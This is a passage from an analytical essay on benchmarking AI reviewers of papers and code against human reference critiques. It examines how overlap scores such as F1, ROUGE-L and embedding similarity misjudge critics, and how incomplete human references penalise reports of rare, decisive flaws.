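GPT-4 was also 10.69 times less likely than the referees to comment on novelty. In *Mind the Blind Spots*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in newer models. They took 685 rejected ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024, extracted the strengths and weaknesses from each paper's meta-review (the summary a senior reviewer writes to support the decision), and filled in details from the individual reviews. This makes the reference closer than an ordinary review to a list of the points that decided the outcome.

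A language model gave every point two labels. The *target* is the part of the paper the point is about: problem, prior research, method, theory, experiment, conclusion or the paper as a whole. The *aspect* is the quality it judges: impact, novelty, clarity, validity or nothing specific. The labels agreed well with the researchers' own (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for targets and 0.79 for aspects). Eight language models then reviewed the same papers.

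Averaged over the models, agreement with the experts (F1) was 0.771 for validity, but only 0.126 for novelty among the weaknesses. The highest figure for any target was 0.835, for weaknesses in the experiments. That sounds impressive, but a model could reach it without reading the papers. If experts criticise the experiments in a share $q$ of papers, and a model criticises them in every paper, its recall is 1 and its precision is $q$:

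$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

This equals 0.835 when $q$ is about 0.72. The models behaved somewhat like this. Counting strengths and weaknesses together, their recall for experiments was between 0.89 and 0.99, but their precision was only about 0.55. They commented on the experiments in nearly every paper where the experts did, and in many others.

The novelty gap complicates the idea that models match common objections and miss decisive ones. "Limited novelty" is a common complaint, but an earlier paper with the same result can also disprove a claim to be first. Models in this study mostly missed both kinds of objection. Not every automated reviewer shows this gap. In *PRISM*, human reviewers called the work novel in 59% of their remarks about novelty, compared with 79% for the automated reviewer SEA and 39% for another, DeepReview.

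Shin and colleagues also computed ROUGE-L between the models' reviews and the experts'. The table sets it beside the models' agreement with the experts on weaknesses, where a match needs both the target and the aspect to be the same:

| Model | ROUGE-L | Agreement on weaknesses (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-405B | 0.218 | 0.350 |
| Llama-70B | 0.215 | 0.341 |
| GPT-4o | 0.202 | 0.354 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.199 | 0.368 |
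| GPT-4o-mini | 0.197 | 0.353 |
| o1-mini | 0.179 | 0.385 |
| o1 | 0.170 | 0.388 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.156 | 0.400 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a Spearman correlation of −0.90. The correlation is still −0.74 when the agreement score includes strengths. A developer who chose a model by ROUGE-L would pick one of those that agreed least with the experts about the papers' weaknesses.

Length may explain much of this. The Llama models made the fewest points and o1-mini the most. Extra text lowers ROUGE-L, while extra points give a model more chances to match the right labels. The comparison also covers only eight models. Two criticisms can share the labels "experiment" and "validity" but be about different things, so matching labels is easier than matching content, and even the best model scored only 0.400 on labels.

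A version of GPT-4o trained on the expert reviews came closest to the experts' overall mix of labels, with a KL divergence of 0.022, against 0.081 for the next best system. An evaluator who compared only this mix would have ranked it first, but it had the lowest agreement with the experts on individual papers, with an F1 of 0.306 for strengths and weaknesses together. The model seems to have learned how often experts complain about novelty without learning which papers deserve the complaint.

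### Critical and minor flaws in PRISM

Topic labels don't distinguish a fatal error from a small one. *PRISM* tries to do so on 1,000 papers from three machine-learning conferences. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, extracts every flaw that a paper's human and automated reviewers report. It checks each flaw against the paper, discards those it considers invalid, merges the rest into one list and marks each as critical or minor. The table gives each reviewer's recall for critical and minor flaws, and a score for prioritisation.

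| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found | Prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.343 | 0.281 | 0.973 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.591 | 0.459 | 0.975 |
| DeepReview | 0.332 | 0.228 | 0.967 |
| TreeReview | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.972 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.240 | 0.186 | 0.971 |
| SEA | 0.222 | 0.247 | 0.977 |

Because the list draws on many reviewers, a system can get credit for a valid flaw that the human reviewers missed. Human reviewers found only about a third of the critical flaws on these lists, so a typical human review would be a poor substitute for the full list. Reviewer2 is the only system that clearly outperformed the human reviewers.

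These figures are relative, because a flaw that no reviewer finds never enters the list. The method also favours reviewers who report many flaws. If a list has ten critical flaws and one system is the only source of six, that system's recall is at least 0.6 and no other reviewer's can exceed 0.4. This effect may explain part of Reviewer2's lead, although the flaws it reported had to pass the judge's check.

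It is unclear how strict that check was. The judge found invented minor flaws in every system's reviews but no invented critical flaws in reviews by people or models. *PRISM* presents this as a sign that reports of critical flaws are reliable, but the result would be the same if the judge accepted serious-sounding criticisms too readily or marked the ones it rejected as minor.

The last column measures whether a reviewer puts critical flaws before minor ones. Each valid flaw has a weight $w_i$, 2 if it is critical and 1 if it is minor, and counts for less the later its position $p_i$ in the review. The total is divided by the total for the best possible order:

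$$\text{nCPS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i / \log_2(p_i+1)}{\text{the same sum with critical flaws first}}$$

Every reviewer has a prioritisation score of about 0.97, but the formula leaves little room for a low score. In a review with two critical and three minor flaws, putting the critical flaws last still gives 0.82, and a random order gives 0.90 on average. A review with no critical flaws gets 1 whatever its order. SEA found the smallest share of the critical flaws but has the highest prioritisation score in the table. The score reflects only how a reviewer orders the flaws it found, so a reviewer can score well even if it missed the decisive flaw.

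### When AI reviews resemble one another

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how similar AI reviews are to one another. The researchers generated reviews of 60 ICLR papers with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared the reviews' embeddings. Reviews of the same paper had an average cosine similarity of 0.882 when models wrote them and 0.811 when people did. For reviews of different papers, the average was 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude and 0.470 for people.

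Some of the similarity comes from stock questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%. The gap within papers grew when the researchers kept only the weaknesses and questions from the reviews, so overlap between summaries of the same paper doesn't explain it.

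The set-up exaggerates the effect somewhat, because both models worked from a single fixed prompt. The gap was much smaller across all 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions, where reviewers presumably used many prompts and models. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if a commercial detector had labelled them fully AI-generated, and 0.467 otherwise. Baumann and colleagues also warn that embeddings don't directly measure the variety of arguments, since two reviews can use similar language but make different criticisms.

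A little geometry shows why uniform reviews can do well on embedding similarity. Represent each human review of a paper as a vector $\mathbf{r}_i$ of length 1, and suppose any two of them have similarity $s$. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be the average of many such vectors. Then $\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{m}$ are both about $s$, so the similarity between one review and the average is:

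$$\cos(\mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{m}) \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s}} = \sqrt{s}$$

Two human reviews of the same paper have a similarity $s$ of 0.811, because each makes points that the other lacks. A candidate at the average of the human reviews would score higher, about 0.90 against each of them. A critic can therefore exceed human agreement by leaving out unusual points, even though one of them may be decisive.

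The same formula gives a baseline for reviews that contain nothing about the paper. Human reviews of different papers have a similarity of 0.470, so a single text at the average of all of them would score about 0.69 against the reference for any paper. There may be no real text with exactly these average vectors. Baumann and colleagues also compared the AI reviews only with one another, so their figures show that AI reviews cluster together, but not that they cluster near human reviews.

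Agreement among AI reviewers is also weak evidence that they are right. The AI reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human ratings. Across the real ICLR submissions, the average human rating predicted acceptance better than the average AI rating did, though this comparison favours people because human ratings help determine the decision.

### Tests against known flaws

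The most direct test would score one set of critiques by similarity to human reviews and check which of them identify a known flaw. No study seems to have done this. Teo and colleagues came closest by running the same four reviewing systems through both kinds of test, but they used different papers for each.

One of those systems, LLM-Review, is the pipeline that Liang and colleagues built. Teo and colleagues also measured how each system distributed its criticisms across the target and aspect labels from *Mind the Blind Spots*. LLM-Review's distribution was close to that of human reviewers, with an average KL divergence of 0.072, compared with 0.164 for Teo and colleagues' own system. Yet LLM-Review found the fewest errors in withdrawn papers, and Teo and colleagues' system found the most. That system concentrated on validity, while human reviewers gave more attention to clarity and novelty.

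LLM-Review did poorly partly because it cuts long papers short and uses an older GPT model. When Teo and colleagues ran it on whole papers with the same Claude model as their own system, it caught considerably more of the planted contradictions, but still fewer than their system did.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, also measured both detection and overlap. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best combination, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them on a subset of 24 papers. On another set of 70 papers, they pooled the comments of three AI systems and compared the paragraphs these criticised with the ones human reviewers criticised. On average, both groups criticised about 7 paragraphs per paper, the AI systems alone criticised another 15, and the human reviewers alone criticised another 9. The average Jaccard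 index was 0.230, and even this overstates the agreement, because two reviewers can criticise the same paragraph for different reasons.

If the human reviews were the reference, about two thirds of the paragraphs that the AI systems criticised would count as misses. Some of those criticisms were surely wrong or trivial. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, users voted comments down most often for reporting problems that weren't there. But at least one of the systems could catch most planted errors, so the systems probably also found some real problems that the referees had missed. The overlap figure doesn't distinguish those finds from the bad criticisms. It also combines all three systems, so it doesn't show whether the ones that caught more errors overlapped more or less with the referees.

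Other studies measure detection in more detail by planting errors in papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information from the paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two open-weight reviewers tuned for machine learning caught less than 3% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers, while the strongest systems caught more than half of even the subtle errors. Differences this large would make a good test of a similarity score, since a score that ranked those two reviewers near the top would be useless for choosing a critic that finds errors.

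If an error is planted in a paper after it has been reviewed, the human reviews can't mention that error. A critique that reports it therefore makes an unmatched point, which lowers its F1. The score would penalise detection in such a test, however well it works on real flaws. A fair test needs either referees who review the altered paper, or papers that have published reviews and that their authors later withdrew because of a known error.

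## What human reference critiques leave out

A review may not mention a flaw even if it was in the paper when the referee read it. Several recent studies measure how much reviewers leave out, and in two of them experts checked the points that only an AI critic had raised.

### How much of a paper reviewers discuss

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) examines the reviews of 3,900 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. It defines 23 subcategories of comment, such as experimental design, notation and plagiarism, and uses language models to split about 14,100 reviews into single opinions and label each one. On average, one reviewer covers 5.10 of the 23 subcategories, and all the reviewers of a paper together cover 9.23.

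Many subcategories don't apply to most papers, and praise counts as coverage too, so the figures don't mean that the combined reviews miss about 14 flaws. The figures can also hide omissions, since any remark about the experiments covers that subcategory, even if the reviewer missed their worst flaw.

The figures for individual subcategories are more informative:

| Subcategory | Reviews that mention it (%) | Papers where at least one reviewer does (%) |
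|---|---|---|
| Experimental design | 81.60 | 97.28 |
| Comparison with earlier work | 55.65 | 91.21 |
| Soundness of the method | 53.87 | 87.15 |
| Reproducibility | 32.31 | 67.15 |
| Statistical rigour | 6.73 | 19.95 |
| Plagiarism or dual submission | 0.31 | 1.03 |

Take statistical rigour. The papers have about 3.6 reviews each. If every reviewer had a 6.73% chance of mentioning statistics, independently of the others, at least one would do so on about this share of papers:

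$$1 - (1 - 0.0673)^{3.6} \approx 0.22$$

The actual share of references that discuss statistics is 0.20. If reviewers mentioned statistics only when a paper's statistics called for it, they would tend to do so on the same papers, and the share would be much closer to 0.07. Whether a reference discusses statistics therefore seems to depend largely on who reviewed the paper. A critic that always checks the statistics will be scored against a reference that doesn't discuss them four times in five, whether or not the statistics are sound.

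Some rare comments also go with very low ratings. Only about 44 reviews mentioned plagiarism or dual submission, but their overall scores were 1.47 points lower on average than those of other reviews.

### Scoring opinions that the reference doesn't cover

Deng and colleagues then tested whether these gaps lower a critic's score. They split each review by four models into two parts. One contained the opinions in subcategories that the paper's human reviewers had covered, and the other contained the rest. A language model scored both parts against the same human reference, from 1 to 5. To limit the effect of length, the researchers kept only papers where neither part was more than twice as long as the other. The table gives the score of the uncovered part minus the score of the covered part:

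| Model | Correctness | Thoroughness | Grounding | Verifiability | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.16 | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| QwQ-32B | −0.37 | −0.44 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| DeepReviewer-7B | −0.16 | −0.27 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.37 | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Average | −0.27 | −0.35 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.15 |

"Correctness" here means agreement with the human opinions, and thoroughness is how completely the critique covers them. Grounding is whether a comment points to a specific part of the paper, and verifiability is whether it gives reasons someone could check.

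Deng and colleagues conclude that gaps in the reference critiques bias the scores. This is probably right, but the bias may be smaller than the first two columns suggest. Grounding, verifiability and clarity shouldn't depend on the reference, yet they fell by 0.18 on average. Either the uncovered opinions were somewhat worse, or the judge's verdict on agreement affected its other ratings. If the opinions were worse, the gaps explain only the additional drops of about 0.09 in correctness and 0.17 in thoroughness.

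A score that counts matched points would penalise opinions the reference doesn't cover much more than this test did. The judge here rated a whole set of opinions at once and could give a plausible one some credit, whereas an unmatched point would get none. The test also doesn't establish whether those opinions were true.

### Experts rate the unmatched points

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked experts to judge directly whether each criticism was true. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*.

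The criticisms came from the journals' published reviews and from three AI reviewers running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers worked from the preprint and could open its supplementary files and code and search the web, except the publisher's sites. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper. Scientists from the paper's subfield first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones on three levels, then judged whether those that were at least marginally significant came with enough evidence.

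GPT-5.4 then compared criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Two criticisms counted as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. By this standard, 26.0% of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart:

| Rating by the scientists | No human counterpart (%) | Human counterpart (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.8 | 84.4 |
| Highly significant, among the correct ones | 57.6 | 63.5 |
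| Correct, highly significant and well evidenced | 48.1 | 54.8 |

Out of 100 AI criticisms, about 26 had no human counterpart. About 21 of these were correct, including about 12 that were also highly significant, and about 5 were wrong. A score that counts matched points would treat all 26 alike.

The first row also shows that a match is weak evidence that an AI criticism is correct. If a human reviewer made the same complaint, the chance that the criticism is correct rises from 81.8% to 84.4%, which is not a significant difference. A match is slightly better evidence that a criticism is important. A single AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the human criticisms that the scientists rated positively on all three counts, compared with 26.9% of human criticisms overall.

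Errors in the matching probably make the two columns look more alike than they are. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs (its sensitivity, $Se$) and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones (its specificity, $Sp$). Kim and colleagues correct for this with a formula from medical screening, where $p$ is the share of pairs that the judge calls similar and $\pi$ is the estimated true share:

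$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

After correction, 5.1% of pairs of one human and one AI criticism count as similar, which implies that GPT-5.4 called about 7.5% of them similar. If the error rates hold for all pairs, about 30 of every 75 pairs it called similar are false matches. The formula corrects the total but can't identify the false matches, so some criticisms are in the wrong column. The 26.0% is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 15.9% to 34.5%.

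The ratings of significance are less reliable than those of correctness. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness in 85.8% of cases but on its significance in only 59.9%.

One useful AI criticism concerned a paper on using neural networks to compute wavefunctions. GPT-5.2 compared the main formula with the code and found that the paper didn't make clear which of two forms it used. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed, and said reading the code would take too much time to do regularly.

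Other AI criticisms were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on future air quality ignored a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied that lines 489 to 496 of the paper describe a calibration that corrects this bias. Of the scientists' 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers, 37 described cases where the AI said something was missing but the paper contained it.

### Two measures of overlap

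Kim and colleagues measure overlap in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. AI and human reviewers are about equally likely to repeat a human reviewer's criticisms, but AI reviewers repeat one another about seven times as much as human reviewers do.

The first measure, recovery, is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that have a counterpart in another's review. An AI reviewer recovers 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and another human recovers 25.8%. The second, pairwise overlap, is the share of similar pairs among all possible pairs of criticisms from two reviews. It is about 21% for two AI reviewers and 3% for two humans.

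Suppose one reviewer makes $m$ criticisms, another makes $n$, and $k$ of them match one to one. Then:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad \text{pairwise overlap} = \frac{k}{mn} = \frac{\text{recovery}}{n}$$

Pairwise overlap therefore falls as reviews get longer, even if recovery stays the same. Human reviews in the study average 8.8 criticisms. Dividing 25.8% by 8.8 gives 2.9%, close to the reported 3%.

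The AI reviews contain 4.2 criticisms on average. Two identical reviews of that length, with no repeated points, would have a pairwise overlap of 1/4.2, or 24%, so 21% is close to the maximum. An overlap of 21% corresponds to a recovery of about 88%, though the true figure is probably lower because one criticism can match several. The AI reviewers repeat one another much more than humans do, but at most about three times as much, not seven.

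Recovery is the relevant measure for scoring against a reference because it is the same as recall. By this measure, a human reviewer scored against a colleague's review would miss about three quarters of the points. Recovery also depends heavily on how strict the matching is. If two criticisms only have to concern the same part of the paper to match, an AI reviewer recovers 64.2% of a human's criticisms and another human recovers 43.8%. Under that looser rule, AI reviewers would appear to agree with humans far more than humans agree with each other.

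### Code reviews with added comments

Code reviewers also leave out a lot. Benchmarks such as *SWR-Bench* (2025) take their list of known issues from what the original reviewers wrote. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had engineers extend such a list for 200 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from 50 projects in ten programming languages.

The original discussions yielded 391 comments. Six language models, running in two reviewing systems, generated many more, and 80 engineers with at least two years' experience checked 2,145 of them. Two engineers judged each comment independently, and a team of six settled disagreements. This added 1,114 comments to the list, bringing it to 1,505.

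Only about half of the generated comments ended up as additions, whereas scientists in Kim and colleagues' study accepted more than four fifths of the AI criticisms that had no human counterpart. The tasks and models differ, and the limit of five criticisms per paper may have made the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study more selective. But the difference shows that an evaluator needs to check some unmatched points before assuming that most are right or most are wrong.

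The models and the original reviewers rarely made the same comments. Together, the models found only 31 of the 391 original comments. The final list has 1,145 comments from the models, and the original reviewers had made only those 31. Scoring against the original comments alone would have counted 97% of the models' valid comments as errors. Looser matching would lower that percentage somewhat, because two comments counted as the same only if they concerned the same fragment of code and had the same core intent.

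A valid comment can be minor. The full list contains 709 code defects, 626 problems of maintainability or readability, 117 performance problems and 53 security weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues don't break these down by source, but at least 318 of the additions must be about code defects, because there were only 391 original comments. One comment warns that a missing check could crash the program, while another asks the programmer to remove an empty function or explain it. The engineers didn't rate severity, so we can't tell from the benchmark how many of the additions are decisive flaws.

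Even the extended list is probably far from complete. Of the 1,145 valid comments that models made, 1,027 came from only one of the six models, 107 came from two and 11 came from three. If the models had found nearly everything, most comments would have come from several of them. Ecologists use a similar idea to estimate how many species a survey has missed. With $f_1$ species seen once and $f_2$ seen twice, Chao's estimate is:

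$$\text{missed} \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{1027^2}{2 \times 107} \approx 4{,}900$$

This is only a rough guide, and it will be too high if the comparison step failed to recognise some duplicates.

The added comments also favour the models that supplied them. All five models that Zhang and colleagues later tested had contributed comments to the list, so it includes some of their own findings but may lack those of a new model. GPT-5.2 reached a recall of 47.11% and a precision of 7.00% when it was given only the changes and the pull request's description, but the precision figure counts every valid comment outside the list as an error.

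### References that are wrong

Human reviews also contain false criticisms. In Kim and colleagues' study, the scientists picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. On average, 92.3% of the best reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 79.1% of the worst reviewers'.

Deng and colleagues looked for reviewers' wrong opinions without asking experts to read the papers. Their first method groups opinions on the same topic and checks whether reviewers contradict one another. The second checks whether a paper's authors explicitly reject a criticism in their reply. In both cases, a language model uses the meta-review to determine who was right.

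Conflicts between reviewers revealed a wrong opinion in 22.13% of papers and 7.63% of reviews. Conflicts with authors revealed one in 75.72% of papers and 36.76% of reviews. The figures for papers look high because one wrong opinion is enough for a paper to count. After merging duplicates, the researchers kept 108,600 of about 115,900 distinct points, discarding about 6%, or roughly two points per paper.

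The second method is also unreliable. PhD students checked the labels for 50 papers and found 81.40% correct for conflicts between reviewers, but only 66.83% for conflicts with authors. For rejected papers the figure was 50.03%, about chance. Deng and colleagues argue that the rejections biased the students towards the reviewers. In one of their examples, the authors answered a technical objection about graph networks in detail, and the meta-review then rejected the paper mainly for its clarity and writing. But a meta-review that doesn't address the objection isn't evidence that the authors were right either.

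GPT-5.2's agreement score was 3.89 against the opinions labelled correct and 3.80 against those labelled incorrect. Human reviewers scored 3.55 and 3.08. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models may reproduce human mistakes. Part of the human gap comes from the labelling itself, because some opinions were labelled incorrect after another reviewer contradicted them. Mislabelled opinions would also bring GPT-5.2's two scores closer together. Still, its high agreement with the correct opinions doesn't show that it avoids the incorrect ones.

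### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to pool all the published reviews of a paper, which nearly doubles the number of subcategories covered. Given the recovery figure of 25.8%, about three quarters of a second reviewer's criticisms seem to be new, so further reviewers would probably keep adding points.

But pooling reviews also collects more false criticisms, and the longer reference list lowers the recall of a short critique that reports only the decisive flaw. Pooling also can't supply a flaw that every reviewer missed, as usually happens with hard items. Adding AI reviews could help catch those flaws, but a second AI review would probably add less than the first because AI reviewers repeat one another so much.

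Another remedy, used by CoCoReviewBench, is to score only the subcategories that the human reviewers covered. It compares the candidate with the reference one subcategory at a time, so a critic isn't penalized for raising a subject that no reviewer discussed. Building the benchmark cost about 1,000 US dollars in model use, and Deng and colleagues trained two small models to split and label each new review. GPT-5.2 has the lowest ROUGE-L score of the 18 systems tested but the highest average score by this method. However, the judge, GPT-5-Mini, comes from the same company.

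If the reviewers never discussed statistics, that subcategory is skipped, so a critic gets no credit for finding a decisive flaw there and no penalty for inventing one. Reviewers can also miss flaws within a subcategory they did discuss. Suppose they complained only about weak baselines, and a critic reports that the same patients appear in the training and test sets. Both points belong to experimental design, so the judge would compare them and probably find little agreement.

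Experts can rate the unmatched points to credit new discoveries and reject false alarms, but this is slow. In Kim and colleagues' study, a scientist took an average of 4.3 hours to assess the criticisms of one paper. A new version of a critic will raise new points that also need rating. Rating only the unmatched points would save time but miss other errors, since about 16% of the AI criticisms with a human counterpart were also wrong. Adding the accepted points to the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did, lets evaluators reuse the ratings until a critic finds something the reference doesn't include.

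Kim and colleagues tried to avoid repeating the scientists' work with PeerReview Bench, which covers 78 papers and uses a language model in place of the scientists. Recall is the share of good human criticisms that the critic also raises, where "good" means that scientists rated them correct, significant and well evidenced. Precision is the share of the critic's own points that the language model rates positively on all three counts, so a point that no human raised can still improve a critic's score. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 of the twelve models tested, 50.89%, with a precision of 75.49% and a recall of 38.39%.

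The weak part is the language model that rates the criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7, one of three models tested for this job, agreed with the scientists on correctness in 87.9% of cases, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with one another (85.8%). But about 89% of the scientists' ratings were "correct", judging by their agreement rate and Cohen's kappa of 0.28. A model that rated every criticism correct would therefore have agreed with them about as often.

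The benchmark's precision figures also differ from the scientists' ratings. The scientists rated an average of 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms positively on all three counts, compared with 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. In PeerReview Bench, the figures are 88.92% and 53.35%, so GPT-5.2's lead is about 36 points instead of about 10. The sets of papers differ slightly and the reviews may not be the same ones, but the automatic judge seems to inflate GPT-5.2's score much more than Gemini 3.0 Pro's, which is a serious fault in a benchmark meant to compare them.

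## Why missing flaws cost more on hard items

Reviewers leave many flaws out of reference critiques, and the flaws they find hardest to see are the most likely to be missing. A short calculation, with detection rates invented for illustration, shows how strong this effect can be.

Suppose each of $k$ reviewers has a probability $p$ of finding and reporting a flaw, independently of the others. All of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that their pooled reviews contain it is:

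$$r = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance that one reviewer reports the flaw | In one review (%) | In three pooled reviews (%) | In ten pooled reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60 | 94 | over 99 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 66 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 14 | 40 |

A hard item's decisive flaw belongs near the bottom of this table by definition. With three reviewers, the reference has a 94% chance of containing the flaw in the top row. It would take 45 reviewers to reach even a 90% chance for the flaw in the bottom row.

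A critic that found every decisive flaw would therefore get credit for 94% of them on easy items and 14% on hard ones. Its finds on hard items are more useful, though, because the reviewers probably missed those flaws.

### The patients example without the leak

If the referee in the worked example had not noticed that the same patients appear in both sets, the reference would lack its first sentence and read "The baselines are weak and the writing is unclear". Candidate A, which repeats both points and asks for more datasets, would rise from 0.56 to 18/22, or 0.82, on ROUGE-1. Candidate B, which reports only the leak, would also rise, from 0.18 to 6/23, or 0.26, although the reference would no longer contain its point. B's score would rise because it would keep its three chance word matches while the reference got shorter.

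A judge that matches meaning perfectly gives A 4/5, or 0.80, and gives B 0. It correctly finds that B's point isn't in the reference, so better matching can't make up for the missing entry.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), for example, tested language-model judges on answers that were supposed to be based on source documents. A label recorded whether each answer had adopted one particular false claim, so a judge that flagged an answer without that claim appeared to have raised a false alarm. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found 22 valid reports of some other error, two mistakes in the labels, one unclear case and no real false alarms. With only 25 cases, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as about 12%.

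Giving the decisive flaw more weight, which put B ahead in the worked example, works only if the reference contains that flaw. If the leak counts five times as much as any other point, B leads by 0.83 to 0.40 when the referee reports it and trails by 0 to 0.80 when the referee doesn't. Over many papers like this one, with the baselines and the writing always in the reference, the average scores are:

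$$\text{A: } 0.40\,r + 0.80\,(1-r), \qquad \text{B: } 0.83\,r$$

If each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of reporting the leak, B leads by 0.78 to 0.43. If each has only a 5% chance, A leads by 0.74 to 0.12. However large the weight, B can lead only if $r$ is above 0.44, which requires each of the three reviewers to have at least an 18% chance of reporting the leak. Testing on more papers would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

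### When a true point lowers the score

An incomplete reference also makes it costly to report a flaw that reviewers rarely find. Take a critique with $a$ points, of which $M$ match a reference with $h$ points, so that its F1 is $2M/(a+h)$. If another point has a chance $q$ of matching, adding it changes the expected score to:

$$\frac{2(M+q)}{a+h+1}$$

This is higher than before only if $q(a+h) > M$, or:

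$$q > \frac{M}{a+h} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding a point raises the expected F1 only if its chance of a match exceeds half the current F1. If a critique makes six points and matches three of the reference's six, its F1 is 0.50 and the threshold is 25%. Adding a true point with a 14% chance of a match lowers the expected score to 0.48, while adding a common objection with a 40% chance raises it to 0.52. This holds even if the critic is certain of the first point and doubts the second.

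In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved a general version of this rule for programs that assign labels to documents. If the program's probabilities are accurate, it maximises F1 by including only the labels whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 0.5.

The threshold depends on what else the critic could say. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a label with a 10% chance of being correct is worth including if no other label in the batch has a higher chance. It is not worth including in a large batch where every other label has a 50% chance, because the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3. Likewise, a subtle flaw may be worth reporting if the paper has few predictable objections, but not if it has many. A critic that scores only 0.20 would still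 gain from adding the point with a 14% chance, so the pressure to leave out unusual flaws grows as a critic gets better at predicting referees.

Recall alone has no such threshold, because an extra point can't lower it. But it still gives less credit for flaws that few reviewers find, and keeping duplicates in the reference widens the gap. In PeerReview Bench, Kim and colleagues pool the good points of three human reviewers and keep duplicates so that a critic gets more credit for a concern that several reviewers raised. A flaw that each reviewer reports 60% of the time would appear 1.8 times on average, and one that each reports 5% of the time would appear 0.15 times. The first would therefore get 12 times the expected credit of the second, compared with about 6.6 times if duplicates were merged. This weighting makes sense if reviewers repeat one another mainly on serious problems, but on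 a hard item they are unlikely to repeat the most serious one.

### Shared blind spots

The detection model assumes that one reviewer's failure to see a flaw doesn't make another's more likely. Litvak's results allow a test of this for AI reviewers. His leaderboard lists eleven systems. If his 100 planted errors were equally hard and the systems failed independently, the share that all eleven missed would be the product of their miss rates:

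$$0.29 \times 0.34 \times \dots \times 0.70 \approx 0.00015$$

That is about one error in 6,500, but the actual rate was seven in 100. Running the same general-purpose model three times didn't uncover additional errors either, so three passes by one model are worth much less than three independent reviewers.

Several of the eleven systems are versions of the same model, which explains part of the discrepancy. The kind of error explains more of it, since all seven errors were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Nothing in the remaining text is wrong, so a reviewer has to know what should have been there to notice the omission.

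Human experts may be closer to independent. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how experts and language models appraised papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to emphasise the same limitations, while the experts generally differed from one another and named complementary ones. But low overlap doesn't prove independence, because experts would also rarely repeat one another if each had only a small chance of naming any given limitation.

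Differences in expertise can even make a pooled reference more complete than the model predicts. Suppose one of three reviewers is a statistician who catches a certain statistical flaw half the time, and the other two never catch it. The pooled reference contains the flaw 50% of the time, while the formula with their average detection rate of 1/6 gives 42%. If none of the three knows statistics, adding more reviewers like them won't help catch the flaw.

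### Planted errors in papers sent to human reviewers

The best evidence on how often people miss flaws comes from medical journals. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* on the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method deliberately added. On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

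For the first paper, this is an average detection rate of 0.29. By the formula, three pooled reviews would contain about 5.7 of the nine major errors at that rate. This is probably too high, because the errors weren't equally hard to find. Reviewers found biased randomisation most often in all three papers, and Schroter and colleagues particularly warn editors about errors concerning a study's context.

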